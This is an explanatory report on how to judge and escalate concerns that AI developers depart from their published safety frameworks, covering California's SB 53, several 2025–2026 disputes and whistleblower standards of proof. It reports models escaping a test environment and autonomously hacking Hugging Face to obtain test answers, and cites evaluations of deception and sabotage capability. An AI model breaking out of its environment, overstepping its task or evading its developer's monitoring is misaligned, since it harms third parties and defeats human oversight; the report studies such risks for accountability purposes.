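# When to Escalate Concerns That an AI Developer Is Departing from Its Safety Commitments

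## Safety frameworks and what it means to escalate a concern

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of danger will make it act, and what it will then do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish one. The risks include help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems that escape their developer's control. A departure is a difference between a developer's conduct and what it has published about safety, whether or not the conduct breaks a law. Someone who sees signs of a departure has to decide whether to escalate the concern, which means taking it to a person or body with more power to act on it, such as a manager, the board, an authority or the public.

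In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

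### What a framework contains

The core of a framework is a rule that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a working example. It appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI sorts cyber ability into three tiers. A model with tools reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

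Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests with preset score thresholds that indicate the model may have reached a new tier. A high score is not conclusive, so the company also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model and third-party evaluations. It then estimates the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. If that risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures bring the risk down.

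OpenAI makes each of these decisions itself. Its framework describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions. The framework doesn't give the test scores that count as a warning or a figure for acceptable risk, so a reader can see how the rule is structured but can't apply it.

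OpenAI also has an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which covers its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Its rule is simpler and uses two thresholds, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs sufficient safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

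Such revisions are common. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and May 2026, including one comprehensive rewrite. Comparing a company's conduct with its promise therefore requires knowing which version applied at the time. Evidence of that conduct usually comes from the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

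### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Developers began writing frameworks without any legal obligation. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No authority could enforce these promises. The voluntary frameworks nevertheless became a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the EU, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

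California turned the promise into a legal duty with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, approved it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers already published frameworks as good practice, but finds that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of the company's internal use of its models.

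The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "very light-touch" and observed that developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company's obligations therefore depend on the wording of its own framework. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, note that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine. A developer whose framework promises little, or is vague, has fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking. It may also lawfully weaken a promise if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

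Two size thresholds determine who has these duties. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework, but smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count may have missed some developers. The facts that developers must publish with each model do not include the computing power used to train it, so outsiders may have to take a company's word on whether the law applies to it.

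SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI objects that this definition excludes a cyberattack in which a human directs the model, however great the damage, and hundreds of deaths that one model causes at different times and in different ways.

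A separate term, critical safety incident, covers events that a developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. There are four:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
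- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require that harm has already happened. A break-in by an AI agent that injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars would probably qualify only under the fourth. Much of what might worry an employee is not an incident in this sense. For example, a company that releases a model without a test its framework requires may have violated SB 53 even though no incident has occurred.

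Other jurisdictions have adopted similar rules. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how developers can meet their safety duties under the EU AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, the companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have had to comply since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to begin a year later. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the California law but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In July 2026, Illinois adopted the first requirement for annual independent audits of large developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier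 AI Systems*.

### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Under a rule like OpenAI's on cyberattacks, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and decides how much remaining risk to accept. One practical reason for this is that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own risk management and relies on government to check their claims.

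So far, the checking is the weaker part. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill before passing it. In a November 2026 forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) finds that state law still does not require any developer to undergo an audit, although the governor has asked for recommendations on mandatory verification. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and it sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

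Outsiders can notice some failures, such as a missing system card or an attack on another company, but they are unlikely to notice a late test or a weak method behind a reassuring score. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the deadline, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. The public learned of these lapses because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish them. If a company does neither, the information has to come from someone who works there.

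### Who escalates, and to whom

Employees, regulators and the public are in different positions when deciding whether to escalate a concern. Employees know the most, but each may see only part of the process, and they risk their jobs. A regulator can demand documents that nobody else outside the company can obtain, but it may not know there is anything to request. The public, including journalists and independent researchers, relies mainly on what developers publish and insiders disclose.

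In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman named the two responses open to a member of a declining organisation: voice, which is objecting to what the organisation does in order to change it, and exit, which is leaving.

For an employee who chooses voice, the usual steps run from the smallest audience to the largest:

1. A question to a colleague or manager. Many concerns end here, because the test took place under another name or the company had already changed the rule. Anthropic created a route in February 2026 for informal inquiries about possible violations of its policy.
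2. A formal internal report, which puts the concern on record. SB 53 obliges large developers to offer an anonymous channel to employees whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents.
3. The board, or a body with similar oversight. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which stands outside the company's management, can request an external review of its risk reports.
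4. An authority. In California this usually means the attorney general; in the EU, the European AI Office runs an online tool for whistleblowers.
5. The public, through the press, an open letter or testimony.

The law does not require this order. LawAI points out that employees in California may go to an authority first and still be protected from retaliation. The steps are in this order because each tends to have more serious consequences than the last and to be harder to undo. An employee can withdraw a question to a manager the same afternoon, but nobody can take back a newspaper story. Regulators and the public get involved at later steps. A regulator often starts with someone else's report, then chooses between a request for information, a formal inquiry and a lawsuit. Any member of the public may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

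### The two errors

Each step has its own escalation threshold, the combination of likelihood, severity and evidence at which the step becomes justified. Any threshold leaves room for two errors. A false alarm occurs when someone escalates a concern that turns out to have an innocent explanation or to pose no real danger. This may damage a reputation, needlessly delay a useful product, or make people take the next warning less seriously. A missed danger occurs when someone doesn't escalate a concern that was sound. Given the harms that safety frameworks address, many people could die as a result.

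A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, and a higher one does the reverse. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, but gathering it takes time, during which the danger may grow. Ziosi and her co-authors describe a similar dilemma for lawmakers, who risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait.

Developers face the same trade-off when they test their models, and in some cases they have chosen to accept false alarms. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. If the models had not crossed it, the result is an unnecessary safeguard. An employee who asks a manager about a missing test takes a similarly small risk, so they need little evidence. Accusing the company in public on the same evidence could end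 the employee's career and drive away the company's customers, so that step requires stronger proof, a graver danger, or the failure of earlier steps.

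## What counts as a departure from a published commitment

To find a departure, a person has to compare the wording of a commitment with what the developer did. In most of the disputes of 2025 and 2026, the company and its critics agreed on much of what happened but disagreed about what the commitment required. Someone with a concern should therefore start by finding the exact clause in the version that applied at the time.

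Many of the public accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit whose Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents several of its cases. The group objects to companies writing the standards they judge themselves by, so its reading of a clause needs checking against the developer's policy and its reply to the accusation.

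### A disputed reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

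OpenAI had described the gap itself in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company said that it monitored internal use of the model with a delay, and that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI argued that its framework did not require the safeguards for this model. In a note near the end of the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The company wrote that it intended the safeguards to apply when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests,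 and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as risk management, because a model that is good at hacking but cannot work alone for long would struggle to copy itself out of the company or to sabotage research unnoticed. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. OpenAI also published its interpretation together with the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that a company that finds its own rule unclear should clarify it before a release.

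The evidence on autonomy was thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark. The system card also includes some evidence against OpenAI's position. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Other outside tests favour OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deception, although the model was very capable of sabotage when told to attempt it.

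OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three cyber tests, and OpenAI applied the rating because it could not rule that level out. On autonomy, it accepted the lack of a demonstration as enough reason not to treat the model as autonomous. If it had been as cautious there, it would probably have had to treat the model as autonomous and put the safeguards in place.

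The documents show that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework required, on a natural reading, and that it disclosed their absence. They do not establish that it broke the law. Whether it did depends on which reading a court would accept, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

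The defence would be harder to use for later models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (July 2026), Nolan reported that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

### An omitted step: the missing risk tiers

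OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has a three-tier scale for most of them. The Midas Project says OpenAI then failed to rate its models on that scale, and alleges that the company broke California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for its three major releases since May: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

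OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments of these models, remains the foundation of its approach. This explains why OpenAI used the older ratings, but not why the tiers were missing.

The framework is worded more loosely than the accusation implies. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but the framework does not commit it to publishing a tier for each model. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, or decided that a tier was not practicable.

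SB 53 gives a developer less discretion than the framework does. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer must publish, with each new model, summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and the results. It may put them in a system card. So the legal question is whether OpenAI published the result of each assessment in some form, whatever label it used.

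For cyberattacks, the definition of Tier 2 closely matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, and Tier 3 closely matches Critical. An informed reader could therefore work out the tier when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The framework has no scale for harmful manipulation. OpenAI described its approach there as exploratory and argued that monitoring after release suits the risk better than testing beforehand, so a missing tier in that category is not much of a departure.

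Loss of control is the most serious gap. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of this risk. This slightly overstates the gap, because OpenAI does test under that framework for a model's ability to improve AI systems, and the newer framework counts self-improvement as one source of loss of control. But the newer framework's tiers also depend on whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring. OpenAI calls that part of the scale exploratory, yet it also wrote that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra and published no summary, the accusation is strong for loss of control. If it made no estimate, the problem is instead that it told the public it makes them.

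### A narrowed scope: xAI and Google

A company may also acknowledge a rule but argue that it doesn't cover a particular model. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

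If the limit exists to protect people who ask a chatbot for information, a tool that writes software may not need it. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, because it takes actions as well as answering questions. Her account mentions no exception for coding models in the framework. If there was none, the release was a clear departure from a numerical promise, though a voluntary one, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. She also reports 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. A result so close to the limit may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask how xAI ran the test and how many times.

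An employee could test xAI's explanation by finding out when the company decided to exempt coding models. If the company recorded that decision before anyone had seen the score, that would suggest a real difference in purpose. If the exemption first appeared afterwards, it would look more like an excuse.

Google's case concerns an update rather than a type of product. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Comparing a reasoning mode with the ordinary model may exaggerate the update's effect, but a difference this large at least needs an explanation.

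The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google said that it had also carried out extra safety evaluations, and that these showed it could release the update safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for seven days users had access to a model whose evaluation Google had not published.

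That inference is plausible but unproven, and only Google can say which model was running. If Google did perform the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test, and the remaining complaint is that it published the results late or not at all. That could be a legal matter under SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The developer's own framework must explain how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the dispute would again depend largon the company's definition. Google's revenue is far above the law's threshold, so the law applies to it if it has used enough computing power to train a model, a figure it does not have to publish.

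### A disputed trigger: "Critical" cyber capability

Some safeguards are required only once a model reaches a threshold. A developer that is slow to recognise that a model has reached it can postpone the safeguards without denying that they are required.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" when a model has Critical cyber capability, until it has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical level. Calvin thought the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had publicly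 rated GPT-5.6, the released model involved, only High. It did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once a review was complete.

A model can qualify as Critical in the same two ways that it can qualify for the top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. The first is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that a plain reading favoured the critics, but he conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The attack might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. An attack on one company also does not show that a model could break into many.

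The other way to qualify is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The critics have a better case here, because the models were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI could still reply that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that the models combined known techniques rather than inventing a new strategy. The framework doesn't define "hardened" or "novel" precisely enough to rule out these replies.

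OpenAI's past practice is a reason not to wait for certainty. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. By that standard, the question in July was whether OpenAI could rule out Critical capability, which is difficult after an autonomous break-in at another company. However, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not commit OpenAI to the same caution every time.

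In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra over critical cyber risk and kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller work continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By the time it released Astra in September, it had rated the model Critical. That does not prove that OpenAI had enough evidence for the rating in July. An investigator would learn more by asking what development continued between the attack and the slowdown, and who allowed it.

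Even a confirmed Critical rating would have required less than the word "halt" suggests. As Nolan quotes the clause, development stops until OpenAI has specified the standards its safeguards must meet, so a company could satisfy the wording by writing those standards down. OpenAI's own summary of the framework is stricter because it requires sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models.

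### A rewritten promise: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

Gallagher reports two reasons the company gave. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that the old rule distorted the company's judgement. He said that finding a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, so there was great pressure to find that it hadn't. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

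Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her account, Anthropic's detailed commitments are therefore voluntary and its legally binding ones are vague. OpenAI (2026) similarly keeps the practices that go beyond legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework. A company might reasonably keep such practices out of a legal document to avoid risking a fine for failing to do something the law does not require. But the public then cannot rely on the state to enforce the stronger commitments.

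Openly weakening a promise is not a departure in the narrow sense, because a company that changes its policy, says so, and then follows the new version has done what its current document says. SB 53 allows for changes to frameworks, as long as the developer publishes and justifies any material change. Testing methods improve, and some early thresholds will prove misplaced. If companies could never retract a commitment, they would make fewer and vaguer ones. Karnofsky also argues that a strict rule can do harm if it tempts a company to misjudge its own tests. A weaker rule that people apply honestly may protect the public better.

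The argument on the other side is that a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so withdrawing it for that reason removes the protection just when it is needed. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Lawmakers in California and New York had also relied on these policies, building their rules around the companies' own frameworks partly on the assumption that the frameworks had substance. Anthropic's revised policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise that leading developers made in Seoul in 2024 to hold back models whose risks were too high.

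Openly rewriting a framework should probably not count as a departure from it, although the rewrite may depart from another promise that the company has not withdrawn. A rewrite can also hide an ordinary departure, so the dates matter. The old text governs whatever the company did before the change. If a model had already met the old condition for a pause when the company deleted that condition, the company broke its promise before removing it. SB 53 allows developers 30 days to publish a change, so a developer could weaken its framework, release a model under the new version, and publish the change afterwards.

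Changes that a developer makes openly also deserve scrutiny when they remove a whole subject. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back as a category in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice. Neither change broke a promise then in force, but for a year a person worried about this risk could cite no clause on it in OpenAI's main framework.

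### A self-reported lapse: Anthropic in 2024

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had run a round of evaluations late and that some of its tests were weak. These were failures of procedure, and there was little to dispute, since Anthropic had found them itself by comparing its conduct with its policy.

The inadequate test was a more serious lapse than the three-day delay. The delay mattered only if the model became dangerous in that time. A test that fails to draw out a model's ability can give a dangerous model a reassuring score, and that error affects every later decision that relies on the score. Anthropic itself judged the risk to be minimal, but publishing the lapses allowed outsiders to question that judgement.

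A departure that the company discloses is still a departure, but others have less need to escalate it if the company describes the lapse fully and corrects it. Treating every admission as a scandal would also discourage companies from looking for lapses.

### Which departures are material

A departure is more likely to be serious if the clause was legally binding, if the company failed to achieve the safeguard's purpose by any means, if it did not announce the change before acting, or if its conduct or statements could have misled the public.

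| Case | Binding in law? | Purpose still met? | Announced beforehand? | Could it mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Disputed | Doubtful, as monitoring came with a delay | No, only with the release | Yes, for readers who missed the note |
| Missing risk tiers | Yes, but loosely worded | Largely for cyberattacks, doubtful for loss of control | No | Yes, on loss of control |
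| Grok Code Fast 1 | No | Doubtful | Apparently not | Yes, since the limit looked general |
| Deep Think update | Unclear | Possibly, if Google ran new tests | No | Yes, if a new model was running |
| "Critical" trigger | Probably not by July 2026 | Unclear until the August slowdown | No | Yes, if OpenAI could not rule the level out |
| Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 | No | No, as regards the pause | Yes, by publishing the new policy | Less than in the other cases |
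| Anthropic's 2024 lapses | No | Yes for the delay, less so for weak tests | No, disclosed afterwards | Only until the disclosure |

Whether a clause is binding mainly determines where someone can take a concern, and has little bearing on how dangerous the conduct is. The state can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it published under SB 53, but authorities have fewer ways to act on a broken voluntary promise. A document's legal status can also be uncertain or change. In February 2026, Nolan treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In July, after OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document, she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

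The purpose of the safeguard should matter most, because it links the commitment's wording to the harm the commitment is meant to prevent. If OpenAI tested Astra thoroughly for loss of control and only left out a number, an employee would have reason to ask for a correction but little reason to go further. The omission is serious if OpenAI never made the assessment, because then nobody knows how large the risk is. It usually takes inside knowledge to tell which happened.

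An early announcement lets outsiders object while the company can still change course. It also makes the company's explanation more credible. OpenAI's account of what it had meant by its framework would have been easier to accept if it had appeared months before GPT-5.3-Codex, when the company had no particular model to excuse.

The risk of misleading people depends on what an ordinary reader would conclude from the whole document. In the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who stopped there would have believed that every safeguard for a High model was in place. The qualification appeared much later, in a section on misalignment and internal deployment.

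A departure is material, even when no law applies, if it undermines the commitment's purpose and the company has not been honest about it. A harmless breach of a binding commitment, such as publishing a report a day late, is still a violation, but it rarely justifies more than a request to fix it. Cases are hard when the company has been open about a change that removes real protection, as Anthropic was. The public then has the information it needs, and the remaining disagreement is about policy.

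### The exemption for good faith

SB 53 separately prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

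Both conditions must hold. A careless claim may fail as unreasonable even if the company sincerely believes it, and a claim that sounds reasonable fails if the company knew it was false.

Suppose a court decided that OpenAI's framework was binding in February 2026 and required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's statement that it was confident in its compliance would then have been wrong. The statement could still be exempt if the company had sincerely read the clause as it claimed and had reasonable grounds for doing so. The note in the system card would help OpenAI show good faith, because it disclosed both the gap and the company's interpretation. Internal messages from before the release in which staff treated the safeguards as mandatory would be evidence against good faith. A company also has a weaker claim to be acting reasonably if critics have pointed out a problem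 with its reading and it relies on that reading again without checking.

Vague frameworks make the exemption more valuable to a developer because they allow more than one reasonable reading. California can limit this by asking for more precise frameworks. Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it implements the law.

The exemption applies only to SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but California is suing OpenAI under a separate law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has replied that the state singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

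The exemption does not cover the duty to comply with a framework. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own rule, that might excuse what it told the public, but the safeguards would still be missing. Someone who believes a developer has broken its framework therefore needs evidence of what the framework required and what the company did, but does not have to show that anybody lied.

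## How strong the evidence must be

Suppose a developer's framework requires a test of hacking ability before every release. The developer releases a new model, and an employee finds no sign that anyone ran the test but doesn't know whether it was skipped. How sure they need to be is partly a legal matter, because the law protects some reports and not others. It is also a practical matter of how likely it must be that the test was skipped before a given step does more good than harm.

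### Standards of belief and proof

The relevant legal standards, from weakest to strongest, are good faith, reasonable cause to believe, more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence. The first two concern the person making the report, while the last two concern whether the allegation is true. A person can therefore have reasonable cause to report an allegation that turns out to be false.

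Good faith means honest belief, so an employee who sincerely thinks the company skipped the test meets this standard even if they have only heard a rumour. But motive can matter. In *Christopher Veto v. The Boeing Company* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on the case of an employee who repeatedly complained of smelling marijuana at work. The court held that these were not good-faith safety complaints, because he mainly wanted to move his desk or work remotely and expressed no concern about safety.

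Reasonable cause to believe also requires facts that could persuade a reasonable person. The Boeing employee did not meet this requirement either. Investigators found nothing to support any of his eight written complaints or about six spoken ones. He had never seen anyone use or possess the drug, and fourteen people who worked near the colleague he suspected had given no sign that they shared his suspicion. The ruling is not binding precedent, but it illustrates how investigations that find nothing can make a belief less reasonable. An AI developer could similarly point to an internal review that found the testing in order, so an employee would need to know who carried out the review and which records they checked.

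An earlier case from the Ninth Circuit (2022) is a closer parallel to the skipped test. SpecPro dismissed an employee after he reported that he was expected to prepare an environmental assessment in a way that broke federal law. Other members of his team may have shared his belief, and the court left it to a jury to decide whether that belief was reasonable.

The employee does not have to be right about the law. In a California case about a company called Green Thumb, an appeal court restored a jury's verdict for an employee who had misread a statute. The law firm Manatt explains in *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* that the law does not protect an unreasonable belief. But this mistake was reasonable, partly because the state's own guidance was ambiguous, according to Ogletree, another law firm. By the same reasoning, an employee who believed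 OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex might have had reasonable cause, even if a court later preferred the company's reading.

The employee does not always need to have seen the decisive document, as the title of the National Law Review's *Court Allows Whistleblower Case To Proceed Even Without Access To Tax Returns* (2019) indicates. In the case of the skipped test, the employee would probably have reasonable cause if a clause required the test and there was no entry where the results normally appear, but probably not on the basis of a rumour alone.

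To show that the company more likely than not skipped the test, the employee would need evidence that outweighs the innocent explanations, such as a statement from the engineer who would have run it. Clear and convincing evidence is stronger. A dated message in which a manager cancels the test might qualify, or a complete set of logs with no record of the test. An employee doesn't need evidence that strong to make a report. The law firm LCW explains that in a California retaliation case, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

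Courts do not attach fixed percentages to most of these standards. In 1982, the legal scholar McCauliff reported a survey that asked all federal judges to put a number on nine of them, and she used the answers to show how ambiguous the standards are. A later survey, *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, asked trial judges to place six standards on a scale from 0 to 100. Some standards fall below 50%, so the law sometimes lets officials act on a suspicion that is more likely wrong than right. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* gives probable cause, which police need for certain actions, as an example.

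Under SB 53, employees need only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The law professor Lawrence Lessig thinks requiring only good faith for both would be simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. LawAI points out that, because the standards differ, an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

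### Calculating a threshold

Simple decision theory gives a way to work out how likely a concern must be before a step is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the concern is true. If it is true, the step brings a benefit B. If it is false, the step has a cost C. Compared with doing nothing, the step gains pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

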